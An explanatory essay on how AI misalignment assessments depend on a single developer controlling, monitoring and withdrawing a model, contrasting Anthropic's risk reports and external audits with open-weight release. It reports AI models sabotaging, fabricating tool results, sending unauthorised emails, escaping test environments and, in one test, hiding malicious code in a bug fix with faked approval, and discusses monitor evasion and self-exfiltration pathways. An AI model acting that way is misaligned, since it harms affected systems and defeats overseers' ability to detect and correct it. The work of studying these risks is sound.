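# How misalignment assessments depend on a single accountable developer

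## What does a misalignment assessment assume about who controls the model?

A misalignment assessment is a reasoned, evidence-based judgement of how likely an AI model's own misaligned actions are to cause serious harm. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) write most of these assessments, alone or with outside help. Such a company normally holds the model, runs it, monitors at least part of its use and can withdraw it. Much of the evidence depends on these conditions, which do not hold for every powerful model. Some models are available as files that anyone can download, and people with no connection to the developer run them, modify them and use them to build agents.

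### Misalignment, weights and agents

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin, but the two behaviors looked identical during training.

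In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models working as autonomous agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. A misalignment assessment deals with harm that starts with the model. Misuse is a separate problem in which the harmful aim is the user's, as when a criminal asks for malware and the model writes it.

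Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define a system as aligned to a person or organisation if it pursues the objectives that party intends. When one company makes and runs a model, the choice of party hardly needs discussion. But if someone outside the company retrains a copy, the copy may pursue that person's objectives and act against the original developer's, so anyone who calls it misaligned needs to say whose objectives they mean.

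A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Training is very expensive, but afterwards anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, including by retraining it. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface). Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. A model offered this way, by the developer or by hosts it has chosen, is called a closed-weight model.

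An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With suitable hardware, a user can run it without asking permission, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) to make a modified copy, called a derivative. People often call these models "open-source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission matters little for questions of control, since the weights are enough to run and repurpose the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that stay inside a company to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code.

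Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They define an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts as it works through multi-step tasks, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or handing work to other agents. Besides the model's weights, an agent includes a surrounding system of tools, memory and filters, and whoever runs the agent decides what goes into that system.

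### Four powers, four arrangements

"A single accountable developer" is a compact phrase for four separate things:

- possession of the only copies of the weights;
- sight of how people use the model and of what it does;
- power to change the model, restrict it or stop it;
- answerability, meaning that auditors can question an identifiable organisation and the law can hold it to account.

When a closed model runs only on the developer's own service, all four sit with the developer, so it is easy to forget that they can separate. Two OpenAI releases illustrate this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b,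 an open-weight model that drew more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped offering the file, existing copies would still work. OpenAI is just as identifiable as the developer of this model and can still answer questions about it, but it cannot stop others from running it.

The ability to monitor a model and cut off its use can also pass to a third party. Many customers use open-weight models through a commercial host, which runs the weights on its own computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies. AWS may run automated checks for abuse and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the host retains traffic flagged by an automatic classifier for up to 30 days, but this rule exempts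 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. A host can therefore have the technical means to monitor a model and still keep no record under that rule. A customer whom AWS suspends can also download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

Private use has no separate host either, because a firm, a hobbyist or a criminal group downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs the resulting model on its own machines. Developers can ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. They add that open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Licence terms offer little control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted them anyway.

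In the last arrangement, no person or company operates the agent. The extreme version is a self-sovereign agent, an AI system that pays for and sustains its own operation without continuing human involvement. If it pays to use a closed model through an API, that model's developer still has some control over it. The table covers the harder case, an agent that runs on downloaded weights.

| Arrangement | Only copies | Sight of use | Power to change or stop | Answerability |
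|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | Nobody | Host, for its own customers | Host, for its own service | Developer for the release, host and customer for the use |
| Open-weight model that someone changes and runs privately | Nobody | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy alone | Disputed, and the person who made the changes may be hard to find |
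| Agent with no operator, on downloaded weights | Nobody | Nobody by default; suppliers of computing may see traces | Nobody directly; suppliers may cut off its computing | No obvious party |

Every row after the closed model describes decentralised deployment, meaning that many parties use the model and no single party can see, change or stop all the copies.

### Evidence about the model and evidence about its surroundings

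Some of the evidence in an assessment is about what the model can do and what it tends to do. Examples include its score on a hacking test and a record of how it behaved when testers gave it an opportunity to deceive them. Other evidence is about the model's surroundings, meaning who monitors it, what it can access and who can intervene.

Both kinds matter because a dangerous tendency alone is not enough to cause a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions required for a loss of control over an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the access and opportunity. The same weights could run a customer-service chatbot or an agent with access to cloud computing, but only the agent would be able to start up new machines or send model weights elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues note that a system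 that is not aligned might still stay under control with sufficient safety measures.

An assessor can argue that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, or that people would catch and stop it if it did. In practice, assessments combine the two arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the properties of both the company's models and its mitigations, such as monitoring and security. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be "very low but not negligible". It also described its prior expectations, its findings on alignment and capability, and its safeguards as "all load-bearing for most risk pathways". On that account, a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially.

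One of those safeguards is a limit on the rate at which data can leave Anthropic's network, which would make it harder for the model to copy out its own weights. The limit would be worthless for a model whose weights are already on a public website. Findings about the model itself are more likely to apply outside the developer. If an unaltered copy is honest in a given set-up at the developer, it should be about as honest in the same set-up elsewhere. That may not hold if someone fine-tunes the model or changes its tools or instructions. Bengio and colleagues caution that evaluation results may depend substantially on how testers configure the system around the model, so the line between findings about the model and findings about the developer's safeguards is less sharp than it may seem.

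Developers have five main tools for producing this evidence or acting on it. A pre-deployment audit examines a model and its developer's practices before release. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a chance to stop between them. API monitoring means inspecting the requests and answers that pass through the developer's service. Rollback means withdrawing a model or returning users to an earlier version. Weight security means preventing people, or the model itself, from stealing the weights or copying them out.

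Developer-side controls are safeguards that work only while the developer holds the weights or runs the service. Monitoring requires the developer to see what the model is doing, and rollback requires the power to stop it. Weight security makes sense only while the developer has the only copies or shares them with a few trusted hosts. Staged release needs a next step that the developer can still withhold. The audit depends least on continuing control, because the auditors do their work before anyone outside has the model.

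### What existing protocols take for granted

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier risk framework for frontier models, stage by stage, to see what would still work after an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, wrote the earlier framework with Shanghai AI Lab and the 2026 paper with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models and publishes their weights. Many of the earlier protocols "assume that the developer retains control over deployment", for example that it can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. Publishing the weights moves the capacity for oversight from the developer to whoever hosts, adapts and uses the model. Several of the earlier framework's main mitigations therefore fail: identity checks on users, restrictions on API inputs and outputs,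 and oversight of where the model runs.

This admission is believable because Concordia AI was describing a gap in a framework it had helped write, and Z.AI has no obvious interest in making open release look harder to manage. But their new framework is mainly about misuse and accidents and doesn't list loss of control as a risk, so applying the admission to misalignment requires a further inference. Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 supports most of that inference, because Anthropic counts monitoring and security among the things that keep the risk low.

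Even closed models do not always fit the first row of the table. Anthropic sells access to Claude both directly and through Bedrock. When a company supplies a model to Bedrock, AWS copies the company's software into accounts that the company cannot enter, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported a break with this practice when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026. Customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review.

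The arrangement has since changed again. AWS's *Data retention* lists the sharing option as a legacy setting that no longer sends anything to the model's supplier. AWS itself now keeps traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers in one enterprise programme are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. AWS does not have to keep any traffic for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

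A second company holds copies of a closed model and sees traffic that the developer does not. This is still far from decentralised deployment, because both companies are identifiable and a contract binds them. Anthropic has made human review a condition of access to the newer models and decides which customers may use Claude without any data retention.

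## How is misalignment risk assessed at a developer that controls its own models?

Anthropic trains Claude, relies on it for much of its own work and publishes long reports on how its models' own actions might contribute to a catastrophe. Inside the company, Anthropic has every power over Claude that a developer can have. Its assessments are therefore a useful baseline for judging what changes when a developer gives up some of those powers.

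The first assessment was a pilot report of October 2025, in which Samuel Bowman and three co-authors examined the models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. They put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed their work independently. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people, which nobody could have collected from the weights alone.

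Such reports became a standing commitment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), this version introduced Risk Reports covering all deployed models. Anthropic already published a system card with each release, describing the new model's capabilities and behavior. A Risk Report covers the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally.

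### The danger Anthropic had in mind

The February report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and the fourth is misalignment, which Anthropic called sabotage. In sabotage, a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic prioritised forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe to at least one and a half times its previous level.

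The February definition could include honest mistakes in very high-stakes situations. Anthropic had narrowed it by April, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excludes both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

Anthropic expected a substantial share of the risk to arise inside the company. A new model gets its most powerful permissions there first, could gain access to large amounts of computing power, and could sabotage the development of the next generation of models. Most of the analysis therefore covers Claude's work inside the company, with much less on its use as a product.

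### Would Claude Opus 4.6 try, and could it hide?

Anthropic began with what it expected of the new model before testing it. Opus 4.5, which had been trained in a similar way, had been widely used without showing signs of a dangerous hidden goal. Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Opus 4.5 rated each task for this from 0 to 100, and none of the tasks it managed to score got more than 18. This is soft evidence, since one Claude model was judging the conditions that shaped the next, and Anthropic offered it only to quantify its researchers' intuition. The researchers had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce one that pursued a hidden goal consistently or subtly.

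Testers next assessed the model's alignment by putting Opus 4.6 into simulated scenarios, examining its internal workings and reading records of early use. They found a good deal of misbehavior. The model sometimes sent unauthorized emails, collected login tokens too aggressively and made up results when a tool failed. In one test with several agents, where it was told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate and deceive the other agents. Anthropic attributed most of this to over-eagerness to finish the assigned task and found nothing that looked like a hidden plan.

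Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had no coherent misaligned goal, meaning one that it would pursue across many different situations. The company was less confident in ruling out context-dependent misalignment, where an unusual situation triggers a dangerous goal that the model does not otherwise pursue. Because testers cannot try every situation, Anthropic acknowledged that such rare triggers might exist and that some might matter for sabotage.

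A clean result means little if the model can fool its testers. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do this reliably came partly from its mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a secret side task while seeming to work only on its main one, it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning and 16% when the model could not reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That conclusion is sound for a plan that needs many separate acts, but weaker for a plan that needs only one, because roughly one attempt in six succeeded.

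Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models that its researchers had deliberately made misaligned. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone identified 7 of 10 planted quirks. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteur models and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But all these models were less capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic said its biggest challenge was that a model might recognise tests and behave differently in them.

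In the last step, Anthropic considered the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 reasoned poorly when it could not write its reasoning down, so it would struggle to pursue a complex plan in secret. It also seemed unable to manage long projects alone. The evidence on this point was getting thin because the model had reached the top of most automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that improved tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

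Safeguards had to address the remaining risk. Staff reported odd behavior, an automated monitor read a sample of people's work with Claude's coding agent, and a person had to review code before it entered the company's shared codebase. Anthropic described these safeguards as "relatively modest" but argued that they could still be enough, because a handful of clearly detected attempts might lead it to take the model off important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. A model that needed to succeed many times would therefore have to avoid being caught even a few times. This argument requires an organisation that can act on what it finds.

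### The eight pathways

Anthropic then applied the argument to eight pathways, each an intermediate event that could lead to a catastrophe. It expected that a strong case against all eight would give fairly high assurance overall. For each pathway, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest acts would be. It also rated the factors that lower the risk, such as "lack of propensity", which is evidence that the model is not inclined to misbehave in that way.

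| Pathway | What the model would do | Misaligned acts needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | Do deliberately poor work across much safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| 2. Targeted sabotage | Corrupt a few important safety experiments or systems | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Code backdoors | Plant hidden weaknesses for later models to exploit | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
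| 4. Data poisoning | Tamper with the training data of its successors | A moderate number, moderately difficult | Strong | Moderate |
| 5. Self-exfiltration | Copy out weights and run independently | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6. Persistent rogue internal deployment | Run unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | A moderate number, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| 7. Sabotage at other developers | Undermine research at another well-resourced AI company | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
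| 8. Sabotage of government decisions | Skew the information that reaches senior officials | Many, moderately difficult | Strong | Weak |

The three strong ratings for lack of propensity are all for pathways that require frequent misbehavior. A model inclined to misbehave that often would probably have shown it during testing. A single act in an unusual situation is easier to miss, so monitoring matters more for pathways where a few acts would be enough.

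Pathway 6 has the weakest support. Lack of propensity is a moderate factor, and the others Anthropic listed are weak, including the chance that staff would notice unexplained use of expensive chips. The company acknowledged that even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

Anthropic did not rate monitoring as strong in any row, but it said its case for most pathways relies partly on its safeguards. Monitoring can be necessary to the case even if it offers only partial support. In four of the eight rows, monitoring has the same rating as lack of propensity, and without it those rows would rest mainly on a moderate expectation that the model will not try. Removing monitoring would weaken rows 1 and 8 only slightly. It is impossible to say how much the overall verdict would change, because Anthropic gave these ratings in words rather than numbers.

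### Facts about the model and facts about the company

Anthropic's supports can also be sorted by what they describe, as in the next table. The sorting and the final column are inferences from the supports, not Anthropic's own.

| Pathway | Support from facts about the model | Support from facts about the company or its customers | Nearest counterpart for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | No inclination found; training on similar tasks rewards good work | People take part in all critical research | Poor work for anyone who uses a copy for safety research |
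| 2. Targeted sabotage | No inclination found; little skill at subtle acts | Researchers see the work as it happens; staff review code | The same act at another research organisation |
| 3. Code backdoors | None planted in tests that offered the chance | Code review; limits on network traffic | Backdoors in the user's own software |
| 4. Data poisoning | No sign of a motive to corrupt a successor | Filters and spot checks on training data; later audits | Tainted data at any developer that uses a copy to write it |
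| 5. Self-exfiltration | Limited ability to pay its own way | Monitoring; weight security | Independent operation only, since the weights are already out |
| 6. Persistent rogue internal deployment | No power-seeking goal found | Many staff who might notice missing computing capacity | Unapproved agents on the user's machines |
| 7. Sabotage at other developers | No inclination found in light testing | Terms of service; the other developer's own staff | The same pathway, with the user's staff as the main observers |
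| 8. Sabotage of government decisions | No inclination found in light testing | Cautious adoption by governments; officials who might notice | The same pathway, with the government as operator |

Pathways 1 to 4 and pathway 6 take place inside Anthropic, and pathway 5 starts there. They have no direct counterpart on a hobbyist's computer, where there is no frontier safety research to corrupt and no successor model to poison. The chances to sabotage a leading laboratory therefore do not grow in proportion to the number of downloads.

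A company that publishes its model's weights usually still uses the model itself, and its researchers can keep reviewing code, filtering training data and monitoring their agents after the release. Most of the internal part of an assessment like Anthropic's could therefore still hold after open release, except where it relies on the weights being secret, but the assessment fails for copies that other people run.

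Those copies may still be unsafe. Anthropic chose its pathways to suit a company whose most dangerous deployment is internal. An assessor of a public model would need a different list, starting with the places where other people give the model real power. Missing safeguards may also add different amounts of risk. For outside customers of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's only monitoring aimed at sabotage was voluntary reports from users or researchers. Publishing the weights would have cut little of that monitoring, but Anthropic would have lost the power to withdraw or restrict the model.

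In Pathways 7 and 8, Anthropic assessed risk from its models in organizations it does not run, namely other developers and governments. It acknowledged that it could see far less of what its models did there and relied on the people there to notice suspicious behavior. It gave almost the same explanation in both cases but rated monitoring as moderate at other developers and weak in governments, without saying why.

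The column of facts about the model also depends partly on what the developer can observe. Anthropic's confidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goal came partly from long experience with its predecessors, which was useful evidence because the company and outside researchers had seen a great deal of how people used them. A developer that published its earlier models and saw little of their use would have less evidence.

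Anthropic also listed circumstances in which its conclusions would no longer apply. One is the broad deployment of a newly fine-tuned model, because even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The company exempted small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation, if there is no reason to expect them to change the model's behavior. Another is a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what the model is doing. Both circumstances would apply to many private users of an open-weight model.

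When Anthropic changes a model itself, it can repeat the assessment. It did so for Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had lightly fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests in classified government work. Claude Gov cooperated more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended, but measures of deception and sabotage hardly changed. Anthropic also checked a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and found modest increases in deception and self-preservation, though both stayed within the very low range of its recent models. These results are reassuring about light changes made by a developer that knew exactly what it had done, but they provide little evidence about heavier changes made by outsiders.

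### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The company considered it the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model's greater ability and more independent use outweighed its better behavior. Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was so large.

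The April assessment covered six pathways, down from eight in February. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a small group of customers, so it considered the risk from outside use low enough to leave out pathways 7 and 8.

The next full Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August, dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios described Model 2 as heavily used inside Anthropic for coding and other agentic work (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so it was deployed only within the company.

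The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the new argument claim by claim. Anthropic now defined risk as the total harm to expect from misaligned behavior after mitigation. It split this into three sources: misalignment it already knew about, unknown severe misalignment that would show up across a broad range of situations, and unknown severe misalignment that depended on narrow circumstances. For each source:

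risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Eight claims fill in the argument:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which means roughly that they cannot plan and act against oversight without leaving signs.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do catastrophic harm.
3. Severe, widespread misalignment that it has not discovered is very unlikely.
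4. Expected harm from severe misalignment in narrow circumstances is low, though Anthropic is less sure of this.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from the narrow kind.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is widespread and undiscovered.
7. The eight pathways cover the dangers well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

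Claims 2 to 4 keep the first two terms of the formula small, and claims 5 and 6 keep the third small. The other claims depend heavily on the first, and Anthropic accepted that many of them would fail if it were false. A long record without signs of a dangerous goal is good evidence that a model has none if the model cannot hide what it is doing, but much weaker evidence if it can.

Claim 1 is partly about the monitoring, because what a model can hide depends on who is watching it. A model that Anthropic's monitors would catch could do the same things unnoticed on a machine where nobody reads its reasoning or checks its actions, even without covert capabilities. Claims 5 and 6 are more plainly about the company. For a downloaded copy, the last term of the formula depends on whoever runs the copy, so Anthropic's estimate of its own safeguards does not apply.

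Claim 8 would be hard to maintain for an open-weight model. Someone who wanted to train a harmful goal into a secret copy of Claude would first have to get past Anthropic's security. If the weights were public, anyone with the skill and computing power could attempt it in private, and an assessor would have to account for that.

Anthropic rated the risk "low" as a precaution, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already corrected a confusion between the two ratings in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, where the summary gave the rating as "low" and the body gave it as "very low".

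Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, after a mistake in the set-up of an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Both sets of tests ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

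ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives figures for the institute's test. Its staff ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and ten of the runs led to action against real targets. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 separate actions. The most serious of the 19 was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, in which the agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for the change. When Anthropic raised its rating, it had not yet seen the transcripts.

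These incidents are the closest cases in Anthropic's record to a Claude model running without its normal protections on someone else's system. They are an imperfect guide to how a downloaded model would behave, because the testers had given the models hacking tasks. In one case, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A model can make this kind of mistake, and harm strangers, without having a hidden goal.

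The incidents also count against the idea that Anthropic would have noticed. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest of the July cases dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The delay and the disguised code in the institute's test together make an empty record less persuasive, but the delay alone does not refute claim 1, because a late review does not show that a model can evade active monitoring. Casar's office could at least send its questions to a company that had the transcripts and had to reply.

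Thezvi accepted several of the claims but doubted the overall risk rating. He argued that the overall risk cannot be "very low" if the risk of deliberate tampering alone is "low", as in claim 8. This holds if Anthropic used the labels consistently. He also thought claim 6 was close to self-defeating, because widespread misalignment that nobody has discovered is the kind that safeguards have missed. He leaned towards calling the overall risk "medium". The disagreement is hard to settle without agreed definitions of these labels, and the reasons behind a rating deserve more attention than the rating itself.

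### A check from outside the company

Anthropic wrote these reports about itself. Since April 2026, its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report.

METR took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. It assessed whether AI agents inside four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This is the danger in pathway 6, where Anthropic's own case was weakest. METR treated small rogue deployments separately from robust ones. Anthropic makes a related distinction by duration. It classifies a rogue deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage and includes only longer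 ones in pathway 6.

An outside assessor of a closed model needs the developer's permission to see how the developer's agents work, and the developer keeps some control over what the public learns. METR acknowledged that its published report contained redactions and that a company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice. Readers who see four companies in the report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

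## What can an audit before release show about a model that others can change?

METR could review four companies only because they gave it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such outside checks a normal part of the industry. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party examination of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

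The proposal covers only closed-weight models. A footnote explains that much of the framework deals with access problems that open weights do not always pose, and that a developer's safeguards and internal decision-making look quite different when it publishes its weights. A more basic difficulty is that other people can change an open model after the audit.

### What auditors of a closed model can see

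An audit of this kind covers the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at digital systems, computing hardware and how a company makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They list four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. Misalignment falls mostly under unintended behavior. To judge it, auditors might examine the model's internal workings and how the company trained it, read governance records and interview staff.

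Four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

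*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. In the first, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

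The chief executives of both companies have since committed to embedded assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement and called embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

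Under the same proposal, evaluators would examine at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. The first two concern the company's own machines. If METR finds that Anthropic's monitors work well, that is useful to anyone worried about what Claude does at Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded model on someone else's computer. Of the three areas, only alignment could yield findings that also apply to a downloaded model.

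Audit findings go out of date even when a single company controls the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding and dropping it when those conditions no longer hold. This can work for a closed model because the developer knows what it has changed. Once the weights are public, people make changes that neither the developer nor the auditors hear about, so nobody can keep track of which findings are still valid.

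### One audit, many models

An audit before release still matters for an open model, and in one respect it matters more than for a closed one, because the developer cannot later repair the copies that people already have. Brundage and colleagues point to cases in which developers fixed safety problems that government testers in Britain and the United States had found before launch. The developer of a closed model could still make such repairs a month after launch.

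The audit remains a fair description of the file that the auditors examined, but many people download open weights in order to change them. A firm might fine-tune a model to answer its customers or write code in its preferred style. Others want to remove the safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. One audited model therefore leads to many derivatives after release, most of which did not exist at the time of the audit.

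Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this. Their definition of a developer includes an organisation that significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, so that organisation would need its own audit. But the definition leaves a serious gap for misalignment, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without making it more capable, and the person who did it would not count as a developer.

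Most published experiments on altered models concern misuse, measuring how much help a person with a harmful aim could get. Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to its user, so a model that complies with every dangerous request is not necessarily misaligned. The experiments are still relevant because they show how badly tests of a released model can mislead people about its derivatives, and because they measure knowledge and skill, which a misaligned model would also need.

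### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran the most thorough test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers ran the test.

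They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's best internal methods. One round of training brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. Further training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on 264 hacking exercises.

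The biology training raised several scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. On four in-house biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

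The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose only within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless it had hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "High" in either area, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

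The researchers acknowledge most of the test's limits. Their training sets were small and their agents had only basic tools, so a real attacker might have got further. But they did not give competing open models the same treatment, which exaggerates gpt-oss's advance over those models. They also warned against relying only on comparisons, because a series of open releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a big step.

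The failure of the hacking training is the most useful result for misalignment. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the threshold and further fine-tuning was unlikely to make it much better at working as an agent. The hacking results are consistent with that. An auditor might argue that a model is too clumsy to carry out a long covert plan. If a well-equipped team could not train the clumsiness away, most people who fine-tune the model probably can't either, though they might get further by giving it better tools.

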